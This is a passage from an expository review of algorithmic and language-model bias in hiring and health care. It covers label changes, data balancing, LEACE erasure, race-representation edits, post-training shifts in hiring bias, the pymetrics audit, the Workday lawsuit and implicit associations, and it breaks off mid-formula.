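where *n* is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that type of job. After three Tufa hires for jobs like doctor, a fourth would earn an average of 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 points, while a first Aima hire would earn 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. Almost every model then spread the groups more evenly than random choice would. Gemini was the exception.

The bonus rewards even hiring directly, so this result shows that the models responded to the incentive, but they may still have rated some groups as better suited to some jobs. The bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires when groups really do differ in how well they perform particular jobs, for example because of unequal education. It did so in a test where each group was best suited to one type of job. An employer would therefore need to know whether such differences exist before using the bonus,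 and a model that explores too little can't provide that information. Choosing at random among similarly qualified applicants for some jobs would help the employer find out.

A stereotype of this kind is easy to erase at first. The model forms it from the results in the conversation, and its parameters don't change, so a new conversation starts without it. The stereotype lasts longer if the model is part of an agent that keeps a memory between tasks, or if the company trains its next model on the hiring records.

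## Removing bias through labels, data and internal representations

Developers can try to remove a bias by changing what a program learns to predict, which examples it learns from, or how it represents people internally. All three can reduce bias substantially, but they aim at different standards of fairness.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

One of the clearest repairs of a biased system changed only the label, the outcome a program learns to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this kind score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the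 top 45%.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help.

The program predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because the costs understated how ill Black patients were.

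The researchers then trained three new programs that differed only in their label. None of them used race.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

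Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It made the program worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

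This repair aims to make the same score mean the same degree of illness whatever the patient's race, not to select equal shares of each group. The new label may have its own bias, since people who seldom see a doctor may have unrecorded conditions. The engineering company would face a similar problem if it replaced its managers' old decisions with supervisors' ratings, which can also be biased.

Doctors had not corrected the program's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, close to the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised their share to 26.9%.

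### Are algorithms easier to fix than people?

Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both this study and, with Marianne Bertrand, the paired-résumé audit. Mullainathan (2019) used the two studies in a *New York Times* column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, to argue that bias is easier to find and correct in algorithms than in people.

The résumé audit took months of sending fictitious applications and waiting for employers to call. It found discrimination on average but could not show that any particular firm had discriminated. The researchers could test what the health program would do with a patient, and repeat the test hundreds of thousands of times. They also soon had a prototype of a fairer program. Changing the employers would have been much harder, and Mullainathan notes that training against implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

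The argument holds only if somebody has access to the system and its owner is willing to change it. Obermeyer and colleagues had the health program's inputs, scores and training label, as well as the patients' later health records. They point out that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can often document a disparity but not explain it. Someone who saw only the program's scores would not have known to change the label.

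Mullainathan accepts this condition. In the column, he calls for companies to store the data they use to build and test algorithms, and for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine them. US law required neither at the time. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan likewise argue that algorithms can be a force for equity if "the right safeguards" are in place.

*A tug-of-war over biased AI* (Axios, 2019) reports that the column met plenty of resistance and describes a wider dispute between people who want to fix biased AI and people who want to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions. Removing the bias wouldn't settle that dispute, because someone can object to a program that sets bail even if it treats every group alike.

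### Why equal counts are not enough

The health program had one label, which its maker could replace. A language model learns from the wording of billions of sentences, so developers often try to change the training examples instead. The simplest method is to include equal numbers of men and women, but this can leave the bias almost unchanged.

Suppose a company trains a program to recognise people's professions from 1,000 biographies of men and 1,000 of women. The surgeons include 80 men and 20 women, and the nurses include 10 men and 90 women. Although the data contains as many men as women, the program can still learn that a biography using "she" is more likely to describe a nurse than a surgeon.

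*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) tested several kinds of balance on biographies from 28 professions, using a gender gap like the one Proskurina and colleagues measured. Giving men and women equal total weight in training reduced the gap only from 16.0 points to 15.6. Giving them equal weight within each profession reduced it to 9.7, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4%. In the example, this second weighting would count each female surgeon 2.5 times and each male surgeon 0.625 times, giving each sex a total weight of 50.

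Han and colleagues also tried giving every combination of sex and profession the same weight, which increased the influence of rare professions. The gap fell to 7.4 points, but accuracy fell to 74.7%. Some of the gap may remain because groups use language differently, so a program can perform worse for one group even when trained on equal numbers from each.

Balancing does not always reduce accuracy. In a second test, the program classified tweets as positive or negative. The data contained equal numbers of tweets in African American English and Standard American English, and equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, but the share of positive tweets differed between the dialects. The gap between the two groups was 31.0 points. Balancing dialect and sentiment together reduced it to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%.

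Johnson suggested that a program might use race openly to offset the effect of proxies. Han and colleagues tried something similar by giving the program the group each tweet came from as an input. This raised the gap to 65.2 points on its own, but lowered it to 13.8 when combined with the corrected weights. The method requires each person's group at the time of the decision, and an employer may not know it or may not be allowed to use it.

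Balancing within professions is meant to equalize recognition rates for men and women who do the same job. It does not guarantee equal rates, because the weights are applied to the training examples and not to the program's answers.

### Swapping gender in sentences

Developers can also generate the missing examples. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies each sentence and swaps the gendered words in the copy, so "He repaired the engine" becomes "She repaired the engine". If the developers keep both versions, "he" and "she" appear equally often with "engine" in the new text.

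That equality covers only the words on the developers' list, so a first name or a women's college can still signal gender. Developers usually add these sentences during later training, when the model has already learned from a much larger collection of unbalanced text. Crude swaps can also produce nonsense, such as "He was pregnant with his second child", and training on it can make the model worse at handling ordinary language.

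In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this damage. After swapping the gendered words, they had a larger language model rewrite each sentence with more natural context. They then discarded the 30% of sentences whose meaning was most uncertain to the smaller model they wanted to debias, and trained that model on the rest.

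They tested the results with StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped statement to one that goes against the stereotype. As with CrowS-Pairs, 50% means no preference. StereoSet also measures how often the model prefers a meaningful statement to a meaningless one.

| Model and training | Stereotyped statement preferred | Meaningful statement preferred |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0% | 79.9% |
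| BERT, simple swaps | 58.6% | 68.4% |
| BERT, swaps with context | 57.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, simple swaps | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-2, swaps with context | 56.1% | 75.3% |

The added context prevented most of the damage to language ability, but bias fell only slightly further than with simple swaps. On the biographies, the two methods did about equally well. The results also depended on the test. GPT-2 scored close to 50% on CrowS-Pairs after either kind of training, but it had started at only 51.5%.

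These are small, old models, and Parihar and colleagues considered only two genders. The larger model that rewrites the sentences could introduce its own biases. Swapping is meant to make text treat men and women evenly, not to match their shares of the workforce.

A near-perfect bias score can be misleading. In the same comparison, INLP, a method that removes gender information from a model's internal representations, brought BERT's preference for stereotypes to 49.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. But BERT then preferred meaningful statements over meaningless ones only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance.

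### Bias that earlier methods hid

Early attempts to edit representations focused on word embeddings. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction from the differences between the vectors for pairs of words such as "he" and "she". They removed the component along this direction from the vectors for words that are not gendered by definition. After this edit, "nurse" was as close to "he" as to "she".

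In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that most of the gender information remained in the edited vectors. They took the 500 words with the strongest male associations in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female ones. When a program sorted the edited vectors for these words into two clusters without gender labels, the clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors also identified the original association of other words 88.9% of the time.

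A second method trained new vectors that concentrated gender information in one number, which developers could then delete. The classifier was right 96.5% of the time on these vectors.

The information survived because the edits barely changed the similarities between most words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". If a hiring program learned from old decisions to mark down applicants for one of these words, it could mark them down for the others as well.

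Bolukbasi and colleagues aimed to make word vectors equally distant from "he" and "she", and their method fully achieved this. Gonen and Goldberg applied a stricter test, that nobody should be able to recover the gender association from the vectors, and concluded that the debiasing methods mostly hid the bias rather than removing it.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI and other institutions, describes a later method for erasing a trait from an internal representation, with a mathematical guarantee that no linear predictor can detect it. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results.

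The condition is that every number in the representation must have zero covariance with the trait. Let *z* be 1 for women and 0 for men, let *p* be the share of women, and let *x*ᵢ be one number in the representation. Then

Cov(*x*ᵢ, *z*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (women's average *x*ᵢ − men's average *x*ᵢ).

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when women and men have the same average. To achieve this, let *c* be the list of covariances between the representation and the trait, Σ the matrix of covariances among the representation's own numbers, and μ the average representation. If Σ has an inverse, LEACE replaces each representation *x* with

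*x* − *c* × [*c*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ)] / [*c*ᵀΣ⁻¹*c*].

Of all the linear edits that make the covariances zero, this one changes the representations least, measured by the average squared change.

Once the averages match, any linear predictor has the same average output for women and men. *LEACE* proves that it then can't predict sex with a lower average loss than a predictor that ignores the representation and gives everyone the same answer. The proof covers every convex loss, including the usual training objectives. With a convex loss, the average loss in a group is at least the loss at the group's average output. Both groups now have the same average output, so giving everyone that output does at least as well.

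LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose one number in the representation is 60 for every man, 40 for half the women and 80 for the other half. Both sexes average 60, so the number's covariance with sex is zero. But a program that checks whether the number is exactly 60 can identify everybody's sex. If a company used the number as a score and interviewed everyone above 65, it would interview half the women and none of the men. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear, so LEACE does not guarantee that a representation would pass their test.

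He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information survives erasure in practice. They used LEACE to erase attributes from four image models' representations of celebrity photos, then tested how often a predictor ranked a random person with the attribute above a random person without it. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. On the photos used to calculate the edit, a linear predictor achieved exactly 50%, as the theory requires. On new photos, linear predictors achieved about 54% to 55%, and nonlinear ones 86% to 90%.

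The *LEACE* researchers suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless developers know in detail how the data arose. Even linear erasure can harm a model's performance if it relies on the erased information. When the researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same amount of random information left the loss at 0.69.

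### Unequal treatment after erasure

Erasing gender from a program's internal representations does not ensure that it treats men and women in the same profession equally. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how well a classifier recognised their professions. The gap fell from 19.8 points to 8.4, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised the gap to 15.8 points and accuracy to 78.1%.

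A theorem by He and colleagues helps explain why a gap can survive. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for the 100 surgeons in the earlier example and 0 for the 100 nurses, whatever their sex. Women average 0.18 because 20 of the 110 are surgeons, and men average 0.89 because 80 of the 90 are. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal. If it keeps the difference between the professions and shifts women's scores relative to men's by the same amount in each, women must score 0.71 higher than men in the same profession.

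He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever a binary task is associated with a binary trait. If a representation still contains linear information about the task, developers can remove linear information about the trait overall or within each task category, but not both. This is closely related to the conflict between selecting equal shares of each group and having equal error rates. For linear predictors, LEACE equalizes average scores across whole groups on the data used to fit it. It does not guarantee the same score for two applications that differ only in the name.

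He and colleagues also developed a version that erases the trait within each task category. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the trait was having a chest tube. A linear predictor ranked a patient with a collapsed lung above one without 91% of the time before erasure, 73% after LEACE and 87% after the new version. With either method, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still pick out the patient with a tube about 77% of the time, down from 87%. A chest tube is not a social trait, but the same conflict would arise for sex and profession.

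### Editing race in language models

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested edits to models' internal representations on decisions about individuals. They gave two small language models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, short profiles of applicants for university places and jobs. The applicants' names suggested that they were white, Black, Latino or Asian, but the profiles did not state their race.

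For each set of qualifications, the researchers compared the model's decisions across the four races. They counted "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged it over all sets of qualifications, and multiplied by 100 to get a bias score. The score is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts applicants of two races and rejects those of the other two. Gemma scored 13.54 in admissions and 8.55 in hiring. In admissions, it accepted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants.

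Telling Gemma not to discriminate made it worse, raising the scores to 19.60 and 20.34. Several other instructions made it reject everybody.

To find where Gemma represented race, Nguyen and Tan took pairs of applicants and copied part of one applicant's internal representation into the other's. They adjusted which part they copied until the model made the decisions it would make if the applicants' names were swapped. On new pairs, it did so about 85% of the time. They then replaced this part of every applicant's representation with its average across races.

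The bias score fell by 58% to 5.75 in admissions and by 38% to 5.31 in hiring. Overall acceptance rose by 5.0 percentage points in admissions and 2.3 in hiring. This comes closest to equal treatment of individuals, because it compares decisions about people with the same qualifications, but treatment was still not fully equal. In admissions, Gemma now accepted 63% of Black applicants and 58% of white ones.

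Deleting the race information instead of averaging it reduced the admissions score further, to 2.60. In hiring, deletion produced a perfect score of 0 because Gemma rejected every applicant.

The edits did not work reliably in new settings. When Nguyen and Tan applied the admissions edit to hiring, the bias score fell from 7.28 to 2.67, but deleting a random part of the representation also lowered it, to 3.95. When they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everybody. When the profiles stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias, but only about as much as averaging the whole representation did.

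LLaMA was harder to correct. The edit reduced its bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring, and it did not transfer usefully to other settings. The models were small and the profiles only a few sentences long, so the results may not hold for larger models or realistic hiring prompts. Nguyen and Tan conclude that developers will probably have to tailor such edits to each decision. The engineering company would need to retest its edit even if it changed only the layout of its prompt.

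## How post-training changed the direction of bias in hiring decisions

Many employers prefer white applicants. In a large paired-résumé audit, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies, and applicants with distinctively white names got more replies than those with distinctively Black names. Researchers have since run the same kind of test on language models, and most recent models either treat the two groups about equally on average or prefer Black applicants. If models could only copy or enlarge human bias, they should prefer white applicants too.

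### Fourteen models, one audit

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

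Most pairs got the same answer twice, so the gap comes entirely from the split pairs, in which one applicant got a "yes" and the other a "no". GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The racial gap was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

If the model favoured neither group, the split pairs should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts, *b* and *c*, depart from an even division:

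(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 only about once in a hundred times.

The table shows six of the models. Positive gaps favour white or male applicants, and negative gaps favour Black or female ones.

| Model | Released | Only white-named applicant accepted | Only Black-named applicant accepted | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
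|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, had gaps small enough to be due to chance. Gao and colleagues report gender results for 12 of the later models. Ten favoured women, and the other two, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap.

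A model that prefers Black applicants is still biased, even though it hasn't copied or amplified the employers' bias. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference in either direction violates the basic requirement of equal treatment.

A model with an average gap of zero can still be influenced by names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5.4-mini's split decisions favoured each group about equally often, so they cancelled out in the average. Gemma-4-31B leaned towards Black applicants but split only 2.3% of the pairs, so it came closer to giving the same answer to applications that differ only in the name. Some splits may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, or inconsistencies that would also appear if the model read the same application twice.

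GPT-3.5-turbo was less biased in relative terms than the employers Kline's team studied, although its larger gap in percentage points looks like amplification. Gao and colleagues note that the model's gap between white-named and Black-named applicants was 2.12 points, compared with 1.6 points within employers. But the model accepted 91% of applicants, while the employers contacted only 23–25%, according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), who reanalysed the audit in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. A Black-named applicant's chance of success was therefore about 2% lower than a white-named applicant's with the model, and about 6% lower with the employers.

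The audit includes only one model from 2023, so it can't establish that models of that period generally favoured white applicants. The models had to answer in one word, with hidden reasoning switched off in the newer OpenAI models. The adverts gave only the company, job title, location and date, and names were the only signal of race and sex. An employer who asks for a detailed assessment of a full résumé may get different results.

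### A different decision, a different direction

The direction of the bias can also depend on which decision the model makes. GPT-4o-mini favoured women when choosing whom to interview, but Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that it estimated higher salaries for men. They added details signalling the applicant's sex and ethnic group to 2,484 anonymous résumés, leaving the work history, education and skills unchanged. Five models then estimated a salary, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Every model's average estimate was higher for men in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

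Besides the names and pronouns, the descriptions in these résumés differed, with words such as "decisive" in men's versions and "empathetic" in women's. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, three of four models in the recruiter role still gave a higher estimate when the name, title and pronouns were a man's, but only one of four did in the expert role. The descriptions therefore explain much of the gap, and hiding only the names would leave that part in place. Keita and colleagues also cite an experiment in which realistic company details brought back gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female applicants.

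### Comparing models before and after post-training

Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they did not test this. GPT-3.5-turbo also went through post-training, and the 14 models differ in size and training data as well as age.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made a more direct comparison by testing ten models from ten developers, each alongside its own base model. In each test, the model read a vacancy and two short profiles and chose one applicant to interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile to signal race, sex and age, with "young" meaning under 35 and "old" over 45. They ran each version 20 times, ten with each applicant listed first, and recorded how often the model chose the applicant with the changed profile. Every model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations.

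Post-training had its clearest effect on age. Base models chose older applicants about 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones with the same qualifications, and post-training widened that gap by another 3.6 points, to about 5.7. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points, while Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 shifted slightly in older applicants' favor.

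This bias, which Bone and colleagues call new, is new only to the models. Keita and colleagues cite a review of nearly all the experiments published between 2005 and 2020 that used fictitious job applications, which found that discrimination against older applicants was at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. Post-training seems to have moved the models towards a common human bias on age.

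For one model, OLMo 3, the researchers could also test versions from between the stages of post-training. The age gap was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, and 9.3 at the end of post-training. Gadhia and colleagues found that fine-tuning also produced most of the OLMo family's shift towards writing about women. But fine-tuning made OLMo 3 better at choosing applicants whose skills matched the vacancy, so skipping it would not be a sensible remedy. Developers would need to find out which sample answers teach the model to prefer younger applicants, and nobody has yet done so.

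Post-training raised Black applicants' chances by 1.5 points on average, but nearly all of this came from two models. Gemma 3's base model chose Black applicants 7.1 points less often than white ones, and post-training cut the gap to 0.2 points. Granite 4's base model chose them 6.5 points less often, but its post-trained version chose them 1.0 point more often. Most of the other base models had little racial bias or already favoured Black applicants, so the results don't fit a simple account in which base models reproduce employers' preference for white applicants and post-training reverses it. Post-training also raised women's chances by 1.1 points on average, with more than half of the increase coming from one model.

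Base models are hard to test fairly because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. Granite's base model hardly responded to whether an applicant's skills matched the vacancy, so its preference for white names may show how it picks between two names when it isn't really comparing applicants. The tests also used short lists of skills and qualifications instead of full résumés, and they covered only models small enough to run on a single chip.

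### When the models agree

Post-training also made the models agree with each other more. Bone and colleagues count an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. If each model had picked its favourite at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

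Most of the increase came from greater agreement about things other than race, sex and age, probably including qualifications. This may be an improvement, since ten good recruiters would also agree about a weak applicant. But shared age bias also contributed to the increase. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications. An older applicant who was rejected because of one model's age bias would often have faced the same bias in another company's model.

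Bone and colleagues suggest that employers could adjust models with their own training examples instead of widely shared public ones, and that regulators should measure how much different companies' biases overlap. An employer that tests only its own model can find the age gap but can't tell how many other employers' models share it.

### A deployed system and the four-fifths rule

These experiments used invented applicants, but Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of real ones from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games instead of a language model. The records covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

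Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The program then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, about 58% of them. It did not use applicants' names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each program before use. But a program that selects people who resemble the current staff can still favour the groups who already work there, if members of those groups tend to play the games in similar ways.

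To look for racial disparities, Bommasani and colleagues used the four-fifths rule, the US guideline that treats a selection rate under 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. They also required the difference to be statistically significant. For two groups with selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the auditor calculates

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

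where *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The difference counts as significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction.

Suppose a program recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 44 of 100 Black applicants for a job. The ratio of the two rates is 0.73 and *z* is about 2.3, so the job shows adverse impact. If the program instead recommends 30 of 50 and 22 of 50, the ratio is the same but *z* is only 1.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

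Across all the pymetrics applications, the programs recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule for adverse impact. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had also pooled all the applications and found no adverse impact.

Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%. This figure is corrected for the fact that some positions will fail by chance when hundreds are tested. Without the correction, it is 17.6%. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to the 82 positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact. If the programs had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 41,000 more applications would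 have gone forward.

A simple example shows how pooling hides the problem.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse | 180 of 300 | 180 of 300 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 240 of 400 | 210 of 400 | 0.875 |

The finance job clearly fails, but the warehouse job has more applicants and raises the combined ratio above 0.8. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the example of a program that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that opposite biases cancel out. That can happen, but only about 0.5% of the pymetrics positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so most of the masking probably came from averaging the worst positions with others where the gap was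 small.

US guidelines apply the rule job by job, because they are meant to identify discrimination by a particular employer. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its official example seems to merge data from different positions and employers. A vendor could pass an audit of merged data even if one of its programs recommended Black applicants at half the rate of white ones.

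Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory program would have served the employers equally well. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. The study also has no human decisions about the same applicants for comparison, so it can't support Stanford HAI's statement that such tools "increase racial bias".

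### Rejected everywhere

The pymetrics data also show that when many employers use one vendor, the same people can be rejected repeatedly. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Even among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. This is partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them in every application.

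Bommasani and colleagues found no such pattern in the audit by Kline's team, where rejections by different employers looked statistically independent. They think this suggests the pattern may be distinctive of centralised screening. But Kline's team designed its fictitious résumés to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately and well.

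Pymetrics scored 939 applicants with 495 of its programs for the study, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. In a simulation of people applying more widely to the kinds of jobs they might plausibly want, the chance of being rejected everywhere fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about shared algorithms. Suppose two companies each hire one person from the same three applicants. If both use an algorithm that ranks Ana first, Ben second and Cara third, the first company hires Ana, the second hires Ben, and Cara is left without a job. If the companies used different algorithms, a different applicant might be left out, but there would still be only two jobs for three people.

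A good reason not to treat the 17.3% in Bone and colleagues' experiment as a forecast of unemployment is that each excluded applicant lost to the same rival for the same vacancy nine or ten times. In a real market, the rival would take one job and leave the others open.

The objection is weaker when the question is who gets left out. Hedden and Raghavan show that a given group is equally likely to miss out under one algorithm or many if nobody knows anything about the algorithms. But employers can learn from Bone and colleagues' results that models from most of the ten developers put older applicants at a disadvantage. Using a wider range of these models would not help older applicants much if nearly all of them have the same bias.

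Hedden and Raghavan also think a shared algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the results depend on one ranking instead of many. The pymetrics study supports this, since the researchers could compare 1,746 positions only because one vendor held all the records. Hedden and Raghavan accept two other objections to shared algorithms. Several different algorithms can correct each other's mistakes, and they are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of applicants. Wu and colleagues' hiring game showed that trying such applicants is important for avoiding false stereotypes. One system that combined many algorithms could in principle do the same, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build it.

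### The Workday case

A federal court in California is considering whether a vendor is legally responsible for bias in its software. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to thousands of organisations. He claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

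In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, a judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday is based there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

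On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. The applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature or to nearly 500 that had not.

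The argument that employers make the decisions is weaker if their recruiters mostly follow the software's recommendations, as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Bot Mutiny reports that the data Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages, so nobody can use them to calculate how often the software passed over older people. The court has not ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone. Judge Rita Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

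## Implicit bias in models that reject prejudice when asked

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked it to assign a workshop on weddings and a workshop on management to a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to give Julia the weddings and Ben the management. Their paper, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, reports similar contradictions across race, religion and health.

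A model can respond in both ways because post-training can teach it to reject prejudiced statements without erasing the associations it learned in pretraining, such as the one between women's names and weddings. Those associations can then affect its answers to requests that look harmless. Bai and colleagues could not test this explanation because most of the best models were closed to outside inspection.

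In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found evidence that a model's caution can depend on explicit labels. Two small models from 2025 refused more requests when the researchers introduced the user as a Black man. The models refused almost no requests that were in a dialect associated with Black Americans and did not mention race.

### Word associations and everyday choices

The Implicit Association Test measures reaction times, which mean little for a model, so Bai and colleagues adapted it by having models pair words. In a typical prompt, the model gets a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one.

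For gender and science, the bias score is

(share of the words paired with "girl" that are humanities) + (share of the words paired with "boy" that are sciences) − 1.

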